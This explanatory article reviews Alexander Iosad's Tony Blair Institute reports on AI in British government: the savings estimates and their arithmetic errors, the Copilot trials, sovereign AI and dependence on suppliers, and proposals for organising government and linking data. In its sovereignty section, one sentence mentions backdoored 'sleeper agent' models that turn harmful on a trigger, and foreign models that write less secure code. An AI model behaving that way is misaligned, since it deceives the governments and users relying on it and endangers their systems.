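# Alexander Iosad on how governments should adopt and govern AI

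## Who is Alexander Iosad, and why does he want governments to adopt AI quickly?

Alexander Iosad is a policy researcher who writes about how governments should use artificial intelligence (AI) to run public services. He wrote most of this work while he was director of government innovation policy at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), a not-for-profit organisation that former British prime minister Tony Blair set up to advise governments and publish policy research. Iosad holds an Oxford doctorate in history, for which he studied how new state-sponsored institutions helped science and progress win acceptance. Before TBI, he worked in education-technology venture capital and in public-sector and innovation consulting.

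He has since left the institute. He represented it before MPs in November 2025, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Harnessing the potential of new digital forms of identification* (2025), and London Tech Week's *Dr. Alexander Iosad* listed him as the institute's director for a session on 9 June 2026. But the conference organiser Terrapinn's *Alexander Iosad* (2026), a speaker page dated 24 July, lists him as "Independent", and the Tony Blair Institute's *The Reimagined State* calls him its former director. None of these sources gives a leaving date or names a new employer.

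Iosad's work on AI in public services goes back at least to July 2023, when he published *The Future of Learning*, a report on schools, with James Scales and Kirsty Innes. Its main proposal was a digital ID holding each pupil's educational record, according to the Tony Blair Institute's (TBI) *Technology the key to reforming and personalising education* (2023). The report gave AI a supporting role, suggesting it could help teachers with marking and lesson planning. In May 2024, *Governing in the Age of AI: A New Model to Transform the State* (Iosad, Railton and Westgarth, 2024) extended the case for using AI to the whole British state. TBI published it jointly with Faculty, a British applied-AI company that builds systems for public bodies. *Governing in the Age of AI: Reimagining Local Government* (Large, Britton and Iosad, 2025) applied the argument to local councils in May 2025. Iosad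 also wrote *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (January 2026) with Hilda Barasa, PeiChin Tay, Keegan McBride and Jakob Mökander.

Iosad has published less alone than with co-authors. His main solo piece is *AI is the greatest tool councils have at their disposal*, an article for councillors in the *Municipal Journal* in July 2025. That article, his evidence to MPs and his quoted statements are the safest guide to what he personally thinks. He shares responsibility for the claims in the co-written reports with his co-authors. A TBI paper that does not name him is evidence of the institute's position only, and a foreword represents the views of whoever signed it.

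### The doom loop

The case for adopting AI quickly starts from what Iosad, Railton and Westgarth call the "doom loop". They base it on Baumol's cost disease, an economic idea about services that depend on labour. As machines raise output per worker, wages rise across the economy. Schools and hospitals have to keep up with those wages without a matching gain in output, so the same lesson or operation costs more each year.

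To cover rising costs, governments put off investment and hold down pay. Good staff leave for better conditions elsewhere, or never apply. Those who remain spend their time dealing with urgent problems, backlogs grow and quality falls, which puts more pressure on the next budget and starts the loop again. The Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024) gives figures for several of these problems: 37 per cent of the civil service's recruitment campaigns for digital and data posts failed, more than 67,000 court cases were waiting at the end of 2023, and full-time teachers worked an average of 12 unpaid hours a week.

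The authors think both traditional answers, more money and fewer services, are close to exhausted. AI appeals to them because it acts on what drives the loop, the amount of work one person can do. If a caseworker can decide more cases in a day, the backlog shrinks without new recruits, and if the dullest paperwork goes, people may want the job again. They also believe the tools already exist and that a government could see large results within one parliamentary term. So they call adopting AI "a question of strategic prioritisation that supersedes everything else" and warn that scattered pilots would waste its potential.

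However, the loop makes its own remedy harder to carry out, because a state that cannot find capital or keep specialists is badly placed to link its databases and build thousands of new tools. The authors partly concede this, since they ask the Treasury for upfront money for data and want AI specialists to earn at least 75 per cent of the market rate. A single round of automation also wouldn't cure Baumol's disease, because it would lower the cost of a service once and wages would then go on rising. Breaking the loop permanently requires tools that keep improving, which the authors expect.

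### The £40 billion estimate

The report's best-known figure is a gain of £40 billion a year for the UK public sector. The calculation behind it is short.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Public-sector staff costs, 2022/23, excluding local government | £176.2 billion |
| One third of that, as the yearly gain at full effect | about £58 billion |
| Total gain, phased in over 2025–2029 and adjusted for inflation | £199.7 billion |
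| Total cost over the same five years, top of the range | £9.2 billion |
| Total gain minus total cost | £190.5 billion |
| The same, per year | £38.1 billion |

The last two rows are missing from the report, and they expose a slip. Divide £199.7 billion by five and the answer is already £40 billion, before anyone has paid for anything. The chapter on costs first presents £40 billion correctly, as the gross return. A few paragraphs later it becomes what the public sector could gain "after accounting for initial and ongoing costs", and the executive summary repeats that version. The true net figure on the authors' own numbers is about £38 billion. ("As much as £40 billion" leaves a little room, but the executive summary has no such hedge.)

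An error of £2 billion a year would hardly matter if the other figures were solid. Much more depends on the claim that AI could take on a third of tasks. It comes from internal analysis by the Central Digital and Data Office, then the government's digital unit, which the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, had cited. The report words the claim differently in different places. In the summary, AI could improve "up to a third" of public-sector tasks. Later, it could replace at least a third of *routine* tasks in government. In the savings calculation, it could automate about a third of tasks, and the report applies that share to the entire pay bill, which covers nurses and soldiers as well as people who process forms. A third of routine tasks is less than a third of all paid time, and improving a task saves less than replacing it.

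The pace is also bold. The full effect, at £58 billion a year, would bring £290 billion over the five years starting the year after publication. A total of £199.7 billion therefore implies that, on average, nearly 70 per cent of the full effect is in place during that period, or somewhat less after adjusting for inflation.

The £9.2 billion cost consists mainly of £4.7 billion for computing power and up to £3.75 billion for linking data and building tools, with about £600 million for AI salaries. It excludes replacing old IT systems, which the authors estimate in a footnote would cost up to £10 billion over five years, more than everything else combined. They expect the replacement to pay for itself through lower maintenance costs.

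The most damaging comparison is with TBI's own later estimate. Seven weeks later, the institute published *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024), on a page that names no authors. It gives a similar long-run saving of £41 billion a year on the wage bill, or £37 billion after running costs, but reaches it differently, by taking a sixth of a £240 billion wage bill that includes local government. TBI's researchers also expected the savings to arrive far more slowly. After allowing for training and redundancy payments, they put costs at £4 billion a year over the first parliament and the cumulative net saving at about £15 billion after five years, with £1.80 of benefit for each pound spent. Iosad and his co-authors had promised a twenty-fold return and roughly £200 billion over a similar period. The workforce paper is more believable for a minister planning one term's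 budget.

### Cheap fixes for backlogs

The smaller estimates in the 2024 report rely on stretching one good result. The clearest example is the estimate for Personal Independence Payment, a benefit that helps with the extra costs of long-term illness or disability. According to the report, better triage could clear the backlog of new claims in ten months for less than £100,000. The calculation, given in a footnote, assumes 8,000 words per application at the prices then current for OpenAI's GPT-4, which comes to about £0.10 a case, or roughly £97,000 in total.

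That price covers running text through a model, but not building the system, connecting it to the department's records, securing medical data, training staff or checking the results. The authors also assume that caseworkers would decide 30 per cent more claims each month. They think this modest because the National Crime Agency had gained about 90 per cent from AI triage, a figure they attribute to Faculty. The ten-month estimate is also a little optimistic. With 935,000 new claims and 894,000 decisions in 2023, spread evenly, 30 per cent more decisions would take just over twelve months to clear the 233,000 waiting cases, so the authors presumably used uneven monthly figures.

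The paper estimates the effect of AI on hospital beds in a similar way. A Welsh health board cut delayed discharges by 35 per cent with AI tools, and the home-care company Cera reduced hospital admissions by 52 per cent among people whose carers used its software. The paper applies the first figure to the whole health service and the second to all hospital admissions of people over 65, most of whom are neither Cera's clients nor similar to them. Estimated bed occupancy then falls from 92.8 to 85.8 per cent. This is fine as an illustration of what is at stake, but it is not a forecast.

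### From one council to £8 billion

The researchers had better data for the local-government paper because one council gave the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) a list of its jobs, with departments and salary bands. TBI's *Governing in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the method. The researchers matched each job to a British occupational code and then to its nearest equivalent in O*NET, an American database of occupations and the tasks they involve. Where a job title was ambiguous, they looked for descriptions online. A TBI tool built with large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) estimated how much time AI could save on each of about 19,000 tasks, and the researchers weighted the tasks by their importance to the job.

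Large, Britton and Iosad found that AI could automate or improve at least 26 per cent of the council's tasks, saving 1,003,528 hours a year. They valued that time at £29.8 million, using the midpoint of each salary band. To get a national figure, they divided by the number of people the council employs, multiplied by the number who work in local government in England and Wales, and adjusted for pay. This gave 380 million hours and £8 billion a year, or £325 per household. The pay adjustment lowers the national figure considerably, since the implied value of an hour drops from about £30 in the one council to about £21 nationally.

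The paper's key caveat is that councils employ different mixes of people, and a footnote says the count of hours for the one council is probably a slight overestimate. But the calculation also leaves out services the council buys from contractors, where the paper predicts further gains. The £8 billion is a gross figure because the method doesn't include the cost of the AI.

Iosad is less careful with some of these figures in his own article. He writes that technology could automate "almost a quarter" of the council's tasks, but the paper's figure is 26 per cent and includes tasks that technology could improve as well as those it could automate. He also says £8 billion would equal half of councils' "projected funding gap" of £16 billion by 2029. In the paper, £16 billion is the extra amount that services in England will need compared with 2020, before counting any rise in councils' income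 since then, and the £8 billion covers Wales too.

### Asking ChatGPT about AI

The tool behind the council figures came from the July 2024 workforce paper, which drew ridicule when it appeared. Its researchers wanted to know how much time AI could save on each task in O*NET. They judged it unworkable to ask human experts about some 20,000 tasks, so they asked GPT-4. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) called ChatGPT a "dubious source" for Blair's claim that AI could do 40 per cent of public-sector work. In PC Gamer's *The Tony Blair Insitute 'did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results'* (2024), the linguist Emily Bender compared the method to shaking a Magic 8 ball. TBI had prompted the model in two stages, first to classify each task and then to estimate the time saved. Bender did not think this helped, because "no amount of remixing will turn it into a sound empirical basis".

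TBI replied that it had done more than ask the model. Its staff wrote rules for deciding which tasks AI could do, tried them on about 200 tasks, and compared the answers with expert assessments and published experiments before using the model on the full list. TBI called this training a version of ChatGPT, but the process it described was careful prompting, which doesn't change the model. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* also reports a check against an outside study of consultancy-type work. The method estimated time savings of 24.7 per cent for management analysts and 19.5 per cent for project managers, very close to what the study had measured.

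That answers the Magic 8 ball comparison, but only narrowly. Results from two office professions with plenty of published research behind them are weak evidence about social workers or housing officers. Dallas Card argues in *Credible Estimates and Open Science* that human experts might not have done much better, a point the mockery seems to me to have missed. For example, people already use software to compile and analyse data for environmental reports, a task listed in O*NET. A better tool would change that task instead of simply taking it over, so a percentage of time saved has no clear meaning outside a particular office. Card also complains that TBI gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the work.

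This is relevant to the £8 billion figure, which comes from work that names Iosad as an author. It doesn't affect the £40 billion figure, which is based on the government's own "third" and predates the workforce paper.

### What the trials found, and who gets the money

Government trials provide firmer evidence than these forecasts. In the largest, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months in late 2024. The Government Digital Service reported in June 2025 that participants estimated they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. That is about 6 per cent of a 7.4-hour working day, compared with the fifth of all public-sector working time forecast in TBI's workforce paper. The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial over the same months and published its evaluation in August 2025. Staff liked the tool and completed some writing tasks faster, but their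 spreadsheet analysis was slower and less accurate with it. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

These results do not refute Iosad, because they concern a general office assistant given to people whose jobs otherwise stayed the same, and the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's. His reports call for more ambitious changes, with linked data and redesigned services. In *AI can unlock productivity in public services*, researchers at Cambridge's Bennett Institute likewise think the opportunities will require different ways of working. But the trials do undermine the idea that existing tools can deliver a large share of the gain straight away. The 2024 report itself includes a sobering example, the automation unit that the Department for Work and Pensions set up in 2017. By the time of the report, the unit's projects had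 saved a total of just over two million working hours and £54 million.

Even a reliable estimate of the hours saved would not be an estimate of the money saved. Suppose seventeen officials each save 26 minutes a day. Together they free about one full working day, but the department still pays all seventeen. It saves money only if it abolishes a post or leaves one empty, and the other sixteen can do the remaining work. Otherwise the gain takes another form, such as shorter queues, less unpaid overtime or more careful decisions. These may be worth more than the salary, but they don't give the Treasury any money to spend.

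TBI's workforce paper states that time savings become fiscal savings if the government chooses to "bank them" by shrinking the workforce, by around a million people in the version that saves most. The researchers exclude 2.3 million workers in short-staffed professions such as nursing and science teaching because they think AI should relieve those workers, not replace them. The 2024 report describes its £40 billion less precisely, as a "productivity improvement" in the summary and a "potential saving" in the conclusion. In their foreword, Blair and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, write that the money "can be saved". The press release for the council paper, the Tony Blair Institute's *AI can free up £8 Billion each year for councils* (2025), likewise opens by saying that AI could save local authorities £8 billion a year.

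Iosad considers the use of the gains a political choice. Councils could reallocate the time, invest more in some services or put the money "back in taxpayers' pockets", and he expects most would do some of each. A council could reallocate time without cutting jobs, but it would have to cut them to fund a tax rebate or fill half of a funding gap. Iosad's article doesn't include an estimate of how many jobs would have to go in either case.

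## Which AI capabilities should a state own, and which should it get from others?

The savings forecast in the 2024 report depend on AI models that private companies mostly make and run on their own machines. A government that reorganises its services around such models has to decide how much of the technology to own. In the Tony Blair Institute's 2024 report, Iosad, Railton and Westgarth distinguish "sovereign AI" from "sovereign AI capability". Sovereign AI means owning a model from end to end and controlling its use. Sovereign AI capability means having enough control over the "AI stack", and enough confidence in it, for the job at hand. The stack is everything an AI tool depends on, from the training data to the computers that run the finished model. A government can have the capability without owning the whole stack, by building some parts and buying others from suppliers it trusts.

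### Three ways to get a model

The authors want the state to have the most control over AI used for national security. They propose a large language model they call CrownIntel, which the government would train from scratch on open and official data with help from outside experts. The government would then move the model into a secure environment and train it further (fine-tune it) on classified material. Officials would know what had gone into the model at each stage. The authors estimate that it would cost up to £50 million to build and £5 million a year afterwards, or £70 million over five years, which adds up if the yearly cost starts in year two. They say the figure carries "a high degree of uncertainty". In a footnote, they suggest that a model in the class of GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, might be good enough to begin with.

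For legal questions they want a cheaper tool, ChatGB. The government would fine-tune an existing commercial or open model on legislation and parliamentary records, so that officials could ask it about the rules. The price is £2.5 million. Training accounts for about £1.4 million of that, based on 5.8 billion words, about 1.3 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per word, and £0.18 per thousand tokens. The remaining £1.1 million or so would cover development and five years of updates. A total of £2.5 million is very little for a tool meant to answer legal questions for the whole civil service. Fine-tuning is also awkward for law, because the law keeps changing and the model may go on repeating a repealed rule. A tool that looks up the current text for each question avoids much of this problem. The report describes one, Redbox Copilot, which the government was already testing on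 its own documents and planned to extend to legislation.

Everything else would run on commercial or open models, and departments would build or buy hundreds or thousands of tools for their own caseworkers, analysts and ministers. Most would cost a few million pounds or less, and the report's budget leaves up to £1.25 billion for all of them. CrownIntel and ChatGB together make up less than 1 per cent of the £9.2 billion programme, so even in 2024 the authors expected the state to own very little of the AI it used.

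The leading companies now spend far more than CrownIntel would cost. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) puts the cost of training a state-of-the-art language model at billions of dollars. The chips alone for Colossus 2, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI, will probably cost more than $6 billion. CrownIntel's building budget is about 1 per cent of that. The comparison is a little unfair, since one data centre trains many models and CrownIntel was never meant to compete with the best. But a model of GPT-3.5's class would now be much weaker than models anyone can download free, so intelligence analysts would have good reason to use those instead.

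A government can't be certain of the origins of a model it downloads. The 2026 paper mentions the risk of "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger makes them do something harmful, and of foreign models that write less secure code for a geopolitical rival. An agency that fine-tunes somebody else's model inherits whatever is hidden in it. The reason for CrownIntel therefore still holds for a few secret uses, though £70 million would no longer buy a model that analysts would want.

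### Chips and cloud

Owning a model is of little use without compute, the processing power to run it. The 2024 report proposes different sources of compute depending on how sensitive the work is. The government would buy its own graphics processing units (GPUs, the specialised chips that AI runs on) for secure work such as CrownIntel, and expand the AI capacity of Crown Hosting Data Centres, a partnership between government and a private company. Most departments would rent from commercial cloud providers such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Central government would negotiate good rates, but each department would choose its own supplier so that the providers keep competing. The AI Research Resource, a publicly funded group of supercomputers for researchers, would grow to 30,000 GPUs as fast as possible.

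The authors reach their five-year figure of £4.7 billion for compute by taking the public sector's share of the British cloud market, about 15 per cent, and assuming that AI computing grows by 33 per cent a year, plus inflation. Working back from their figure of £2.3 billion for 2030 gives about £430 million in 2025 and a total of £4.7 billion for 2025 to 2029. The budget therefore leaves out 2030, the most expensive year in the projection. The method extends a market trend without counting the extra computing that thousands of new government tools would need. Because it starts from cloud spending, it also doesn't appear to cover the research chips. At the report's price of $30,000 each, 30,000 of them would cost $900 million, excluding buildings and electricity.

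Britain has moved towards that number more slowly than proposed. The research resource's largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 chips, under a fifth of the target. By then the government had promised to increase the resource's capacity twentyfold by 2030. In June 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a "sovereign compute strategy" for British start-ups and £1.1 billion for the chip industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). The state's new investment fund for AI companies also offers each of them up to a million GPU hours, as the UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* advertises. That equals about 114 chips running for a year. These programmes serve researchers and companies, so they don't give a hospital or benefits office anywhere to run its AI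 if a commercial cloud fails.

### Control, steer or depend

The 2026 sovereignty paper applies the idea of "enough control for the job" to whole countries. Its five authors wrote it for leaders anywhere, and none of its six case studies is British. They begin by describing how concentrated the industry is. The United States hosts about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 per cent, while roughly 160 countries have no AI data centres at all. Since almost no country can be self-sufficient, the authors define sovereignty as the ability to make deliberate choices about AI and to keep real alternatives open.

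They describe those choices as a trilemma. A state wants control over critical systems, access to the most capable models, and coherence between its regulation, industrial policy, budget and diplomacy, but it can't maximise all three. Control conflicts with access because money spent on a national model doesn't buy the use of a better foreign one. Coherence fits the trilemma less well, since most governments would regard it as a way to get the other two. The paper's best illustration is the United Arab Emirates, which obtained advanced American computing but gave up some freedom in its foreign policy by accepting US export controls and limits on working with China.

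A government then picks one of three postures for each layer of the stack. *Control* means owning a system, having legal authority over it or commanding its operation, so that no foreign supplier can withdraw it. *Steer* means using regulation, purchasing, partnerships and technical standards to influence a system that somebody else owns. This works only for states with enough market power or credibility to sway suppliers. *Depend* means relying on foreign providers, which the authors consider the sensible choice for frontier models in most countries.

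They further divide dependent countries into "makers" and "takers", and this is the most useful part of the framework. A "maker" negotiates to develop systems jointly with the supplier or to obtain the technology and skills to take over some of the work. They cite Brazil's joint AI laboratories with China. A "taker" accepts a finished product that it can't modify, audit or govern, and may be locked into a long contract. Two countries that use the same American model can therefore be in very different positions when the price goes up.

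The practical advice comes as seven "levers".

| Lever | What a government would do |
|---|---|
| Access to frontier models and compute | Sign multi-year agreements with AI companies, build domestic capacity to run models, bargain jointly with neighbouring states |
| Adoption across the economy | Put AI into growth and industrial plans, prepare national data sets for use, fit rules to each sector |
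| National demand | Forecast computing needs one, three and five years ahead, pool purchases, help AI companies raise capital |
| Interoperability | Require open interfaces and portable data and models, so that public bodies can change supplier |
| Smaller models | Fine-tune open models for local languages and services, share costs with countries that have similar needs |
| Talent and state capacity | Retrain workers, reform universities, create well-paid technical careers in government |
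| Energy | Put data centres near reliable low-carbon power, include AI in grid planning, publish energy use |

The access lever matters most for a country without its own frontier models. The authors want agreements that guarantee a minimum amount of computing for priority sectors, stable prices, uninterrupted service, emergency access and the right to audit. They would spend on domestic inference, which means running existing models, and leave frontier training to others. Domestic inference would keep hospitals, courts and borders working through a global outage, an export-control dispute or a change in a supplier's policy.

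Some of the levers conflict. A supplier will want a long commitment in return for priority and stable prices, but interoperability is valuable because it lets a government switch suppliers. Pooling national demand gives the government more bargaining power, yet the 2024 report left the choice of cloud to departments to encourage competition. The authors call the seven levers a "coherent agenda" but don't explain how to resolve these conflicts.

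### How a health service might choose

Suppose a health service wants AI to summarise patients' notes, draft discharge letters and forecast which hospital beds will become free. It has to choose where to store its data and which cloud provider and model to use.

A state should control its data, which means keeping records under domestic law and in standard formats that it can open without the supplier's help. Storing them inside the country isn't enough, because an American company can own a data centre in Manchester and still have to obey American orders. The 2026 paper warns that this kind of product, which companies sell as "sovereignty as a service", can deepen dependence while looking like autonomy.

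The health service can't build a rival to Amazon's cloud, but as a large customer it can influence the terms it gets. Its contract could require the software to run on at least two clouds and allow the health service to take its data and any fine-tuned models when it leaves. It might also want direct control of a small reserve of chips for the bed forecast, which wards need overnight even if the main cloud is down.

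It would probably depend on a foreign frontier model for the hardest task, summarising long and complicated records. As a taker, it would find out about a new version when the summaries changed. As a maker, it would negotiate the right to test each version on its own cases and employ engineers who could replace the model. A smaller open model on the reserve chips could write the routine letters and, if the main model became unavailable, take over the summaries, though it would do them less well.

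This arrangement costs more than a single contract. Doctors would have to check the second model as carefully as the first, and staff would have to practise switching between them. The framework doesn't specify how large the health service's reserve should be. To work that out, managers need to know how long each task can wait. A discharge letter can wait until tomorrow, or a doctor can type it, but today's bed forecast will be useless tomorrow.

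### From 2024 to 2026

The basic position barely changed between the two reports. Both reject state ownership of the whole AI stack and treat using AI as more valuable than making it. They also favour working closely with large suppliers, making systems interoperable and trying smaller models for narrow jobs.

The advice on building models did change. In 2024 Iosad and his co-authors wanted Britain to train its own language model for national security, CrownIntel. The 2026 paper proposes no equivalent and recommends fine-tuning open models "rather than building models from scratch". It also gives far more attention to the risks posed by suppliers and foreign governments. The 2024 report refers to "highly trusted partners" and says little about what happens if one of them stops the service, whereas the 2026 paper discusses fallback options throughout.

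It is hard to say how much of this shift is Iosad's own. He wrote the later paper with four others, and the press release, the Tony Blair Institute's *AI isolationism "would be a mistake"* (2026), quotes Blair and Keegan McBride but not him. The advice that leaders should "resist the urge to own every model and data centre" comes from Blair's foreword.

### Can a government negotiate its access?

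The 2026 paper appeared in January, and events tested its central advice within months. In April, the American company Anthropic held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because its hacking ability had improved sharply. Anthropic gave the model only to organisations it selected, so that they could secure their software, as the research group Epoch AI describes in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). A government with a good contract for Anthropic's existing products had no automatic right to this one, and the terms that Iosad and his co-authors recommend don't include early access to models a company has decided not to sell. For a government trying to protect its networks, being denied such a model could matter more than any guarantee on price.

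In June, the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to restrict two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to US citizens (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026, *Programmable Sovereignty*). Anthropic said it had received no specific details of the security concern behind the order (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access*). It switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, on 13 June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

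No contract clause promising uninterrupted service would have prevented this, because the company has to obey its own government. A foreign state would also need a promise from Washington, which is harder to get and enforce. Domestic chips would have helped only if the state already had a copy of a usable model to run on them once the company switched its own off.

It was also a fairly mild test, because the order named two models and lasted seventeen days. A service built on an older model could have kept running. That is a reason to run essential services on models slightly behind the frontier, where several are good enough for the job. Iosad and his co-authors foresaw export-control disputes, and their advice on domestic inference and open models holds up better than their trust in contracts with companies.

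Other researchers are more doubtful about assured access. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, draws on a workshop held four days after the models went offline. Its participants thought that many countries no longer see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that without trust, a promise of access is worth less than leverage. India, for example, has data that American companies want, and Brazil has energy. Countries without such assets have little to bargain with, and even strong leverage may work only once, because suppliers will then look for alternatives.

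Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, takes a similar view of countries that tie themselves to one superpower, calling this "a bet that one superpower will remain both willing and able" to provide access. It accepts that the bet can succeed, as it has for the Emirates, which had capital and energy to offer. But it advises governments to agree in advance when either side may suspend the arrangement. Those that prefer to spread their risk across several suppliers should set aside money and arrange replacements before they need them. This is more realistic than relying on a contract with a company alone, because it prepares governments for losing access.

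García-Herrero and Dutta go further, arguing that rules and bargaining fail unless a state has some computing power to back them. They propose that countries outside the United States and China pool enough of it to keep critical services running during a cut-off. They claim only that this would make dependence reversible, since the members could then negotiate their return without being in crisis. That seems right, though they leave open how the coalition would form and stay together. Its members would still need models to run and, for now, mostly American-designed chips.

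### How much to build at home

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks a country like Britain can do everything itself. In *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, a joint report by the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) find that almost no country can feasibly be fully self-sufficient. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which governments map their dependence at each layer of the AI stack and then spread it across suppliers and allies. They also warn that national AI projects can leave taxpayers with expensive systems that nobody uses. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise treats sovereignty as a practical capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI.

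Some of this advice comes from institutions with links to companies that sell AI. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund Brookings, which discloses the donations and denies that they influenced the findings. The 2026 sovereignty paper lists advisers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in its acknowledgements. The figures on concentration make self-sufficiency look hopeless regardless of who funds the research, but they don't show how large a domestic reserve should be. The companies' interests on that question may differ from a government's.

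In an open letter in September 2026, British technology executives asked the government to invest £20 billion in sovereign AI and warned that the country risked losing resilience and influence (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). They have an interest in this, since much of the money would go to their industry. The sum is more than twice the cost of the entire 2024 programme and would pay for a data centre on the scale of Colossus 2. Britain could then attempt a frontier model, but it would have to keep spending at that rate to stay near the front, and hospitals would still need someone to build tools they could use.

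The UK government has chosen something much smaller. In April 2026 it launched the Sovereign AI Unit, with £500 million to invest in British companies, under the slogan that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". The sovereignty paper uses similar words, but there a maker still depends on a foreign supplier and has negotiated better terms. The government means a country that produces its own AI companies.

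The unit's strategy is nonetheless close to what Iosad and his co-authors recommend. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) calls for a "sovereign edge" in fields where Britain is already strong, such as medical research and efficient computing, and rejects a "sovereign wall" around the whole industry. The unit invests up to £10 million at a time and also offers public computing time and fast visas. The first companies it backed included Ineffable Intelligence, which develops learning algorithms, and the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). In November 2026 it backed the chip designer Fractile, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026).

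If one of these companies becomes indispensable abroad, Britain will have something to bargain with. That could take a decade, and the company would have to remain British. Chatham House calls the sale of the London laboratory DeepMind to Google in 2014, for over $500 million, "a major strategic loss". Google's parent company, Alphabet, also founded Isomorphic Labs, one of the fund's first investments.

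## How should government organise itself, open its data and buy AI?

A benefits office can rent the best AI model and still get nothing from it if the office can't hire engineers, reach the right records or agree a contract in time. Much of the 2024 report deals with these obstacles. It proposes giving the centre of government more power over money and standards, while letting departments decide what to use AI for.

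### A unit in Number 10

In early 2024, the prime minister's office at Number 10, the Cabinet Office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) were all working on AI. Iosad, Railton and Westgarth thought these efforts too fragmented. In the Tony Blair Institute's 2024 report, they propose an "AI Mission Control" in Number 10 that would combine the Central Digital and Data Office with the Incubator for AI (i.AI), a team that builds tools for departments. A chief executive would run it and report to the prime minister, because they believe big changes need the full authority of the head of government.

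The unit would have four teams.

| Team | Main jobs |
|---|---|
| ALPHA | Agree AI plans with departments, reform funding and purchasing, write rules for letting AI act alone |
| BETA | Recruit members of the public to test new services, build components that departments can share |
| GAMMA | Reform civil-service careers, bring in AI graduates, get officials modern computers |
| DELTA | Put government data into common formats, build a "National Policy Twin" for simulating policies |

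Mission Control would also set a few goals with deadlines, such as cutting administrative backlogs by 90 per cent.

The authors want the chief secretary to the Treasury, the minister who controls departments' spending, to take charge of digital reform, data and AI. They cite Australia, where the finance minister has this job. The appeal is that the Treasury can tell departments to include AI in their bids for money. But a minister whose main task is to hold down spending may prefer tools that cut jobs to tools that improve a service. The plan also gives digital reform two leaders, and the authors say only that the two should work "hand in hand".

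The pay rule exists because technology companies pay three to ten times as much as government for AI skills. The authors would therefore pay specialists at least 75 per cent of the market rate, which would more than double the salary of someone earning a third of the market rate. They estimate this would cost about £110 million a year, enough for roughly 730 people at £150,000 each. That is not many for a programme expected to produce thousands of tools. The authors would bring in more expertise through secondments from AI companies and contracts with them.

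### Link the data before replacing the computers

Most of the tools in the report depend on records that different departments hold in different formats. The report proposes a "Bezos mandate", named after an instruction that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, reportedly gave his staff in the early 2000s. Every government digital service would have to offer a secure, documented way for other software to use its data and functions. A council's housing system could then check an applicant's income through the tax authority's system, without a form or an email. After a notice period, the same duty would apply to companies that supply essential systems, such as electronic patient records.

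The mandate lets old systems stay in place for a while, because replacing them would take years and the authors don't want to delay every new tool until then. They would pay for the links first and replace the systems gradually.

They estimate that linking would cost £1.25 billion to £2.5 billion. They base this on projects already under way, which cost £75 million to £200 million for a large department that deals with the public and about £15 million for a set of administrative data.

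The next step in the calculation appears to contain a mistake. The authors say that data work makes up 50 to 75 per cent of the cost of a typical AI project, and conclude that linking data and building tools would together cost £1.56 billion to £3.75 billion. Adding a quarter to the lower data estimate and half to the higher one gives those totals. But if the higher data estimate, £2.5 billion, is half of the total cost, the total is £5 billion. The correct range is about £1.7 billion to £5 billion, which would raise the top estimate for the entire programme from £9.2 billion to about £10.4 billion. That is still small compared with the gains the authors expect, but the correction doubles their maximum estimate for building tools.

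A link also doesn't improve the quality of the data behind it. In March 2026, researchers at the Open Data Institute, a non-profit, reported that poor labels and outdated records stopped AI tools from using official British data sets reliably, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK public data not yet usable for AI* (2026). When the tools couldn't read an official source, they turned to news articles or commercial databases, which are often less accurate. The 2024 report does include a "get fit" programme to bring data up to common standards, with one-off Treasury funding. The researchers' findings suggest that departments should do that work before they open the connections, or at least at the same time.

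### A yes or no instead of a record

The authors want government systems to answer specific questions, with a yes or a no wherever that is enough, so that departments don't have to send each other whole files. To approve tax-free childcare, for example, an official needs to know whether a parent earns at least the minimum for their age and less than £100,000. The tax authority's system could confirm this without disclosing the salary. Software would log each request, and AI would interpret officials' questions.

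The report calls such an answer a "zero-knowledge proof", but it isn't one by itself. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, and the recipient can check the proof mathematically. Here the departments share less data, but the childcare official has to trust the tax authority's "yes". That may be adequate between two government departments, and it is much simpler to build than a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs.

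Yes/no answers can also reveal a lot when combined. Someone who can ask whether a person was born before any chosen date can halve the possibilities each time, so sixteen questions are enough to find an exact date of birth within a century. The system would need limits on who can ask what, and somebody would have to read the logs. An AI tool might also misinterpret a question, for instance by checking a household's income when the rule concerns one parent's. The official would see only the wrong yes or no, without an income figure that might reveal the mistake.

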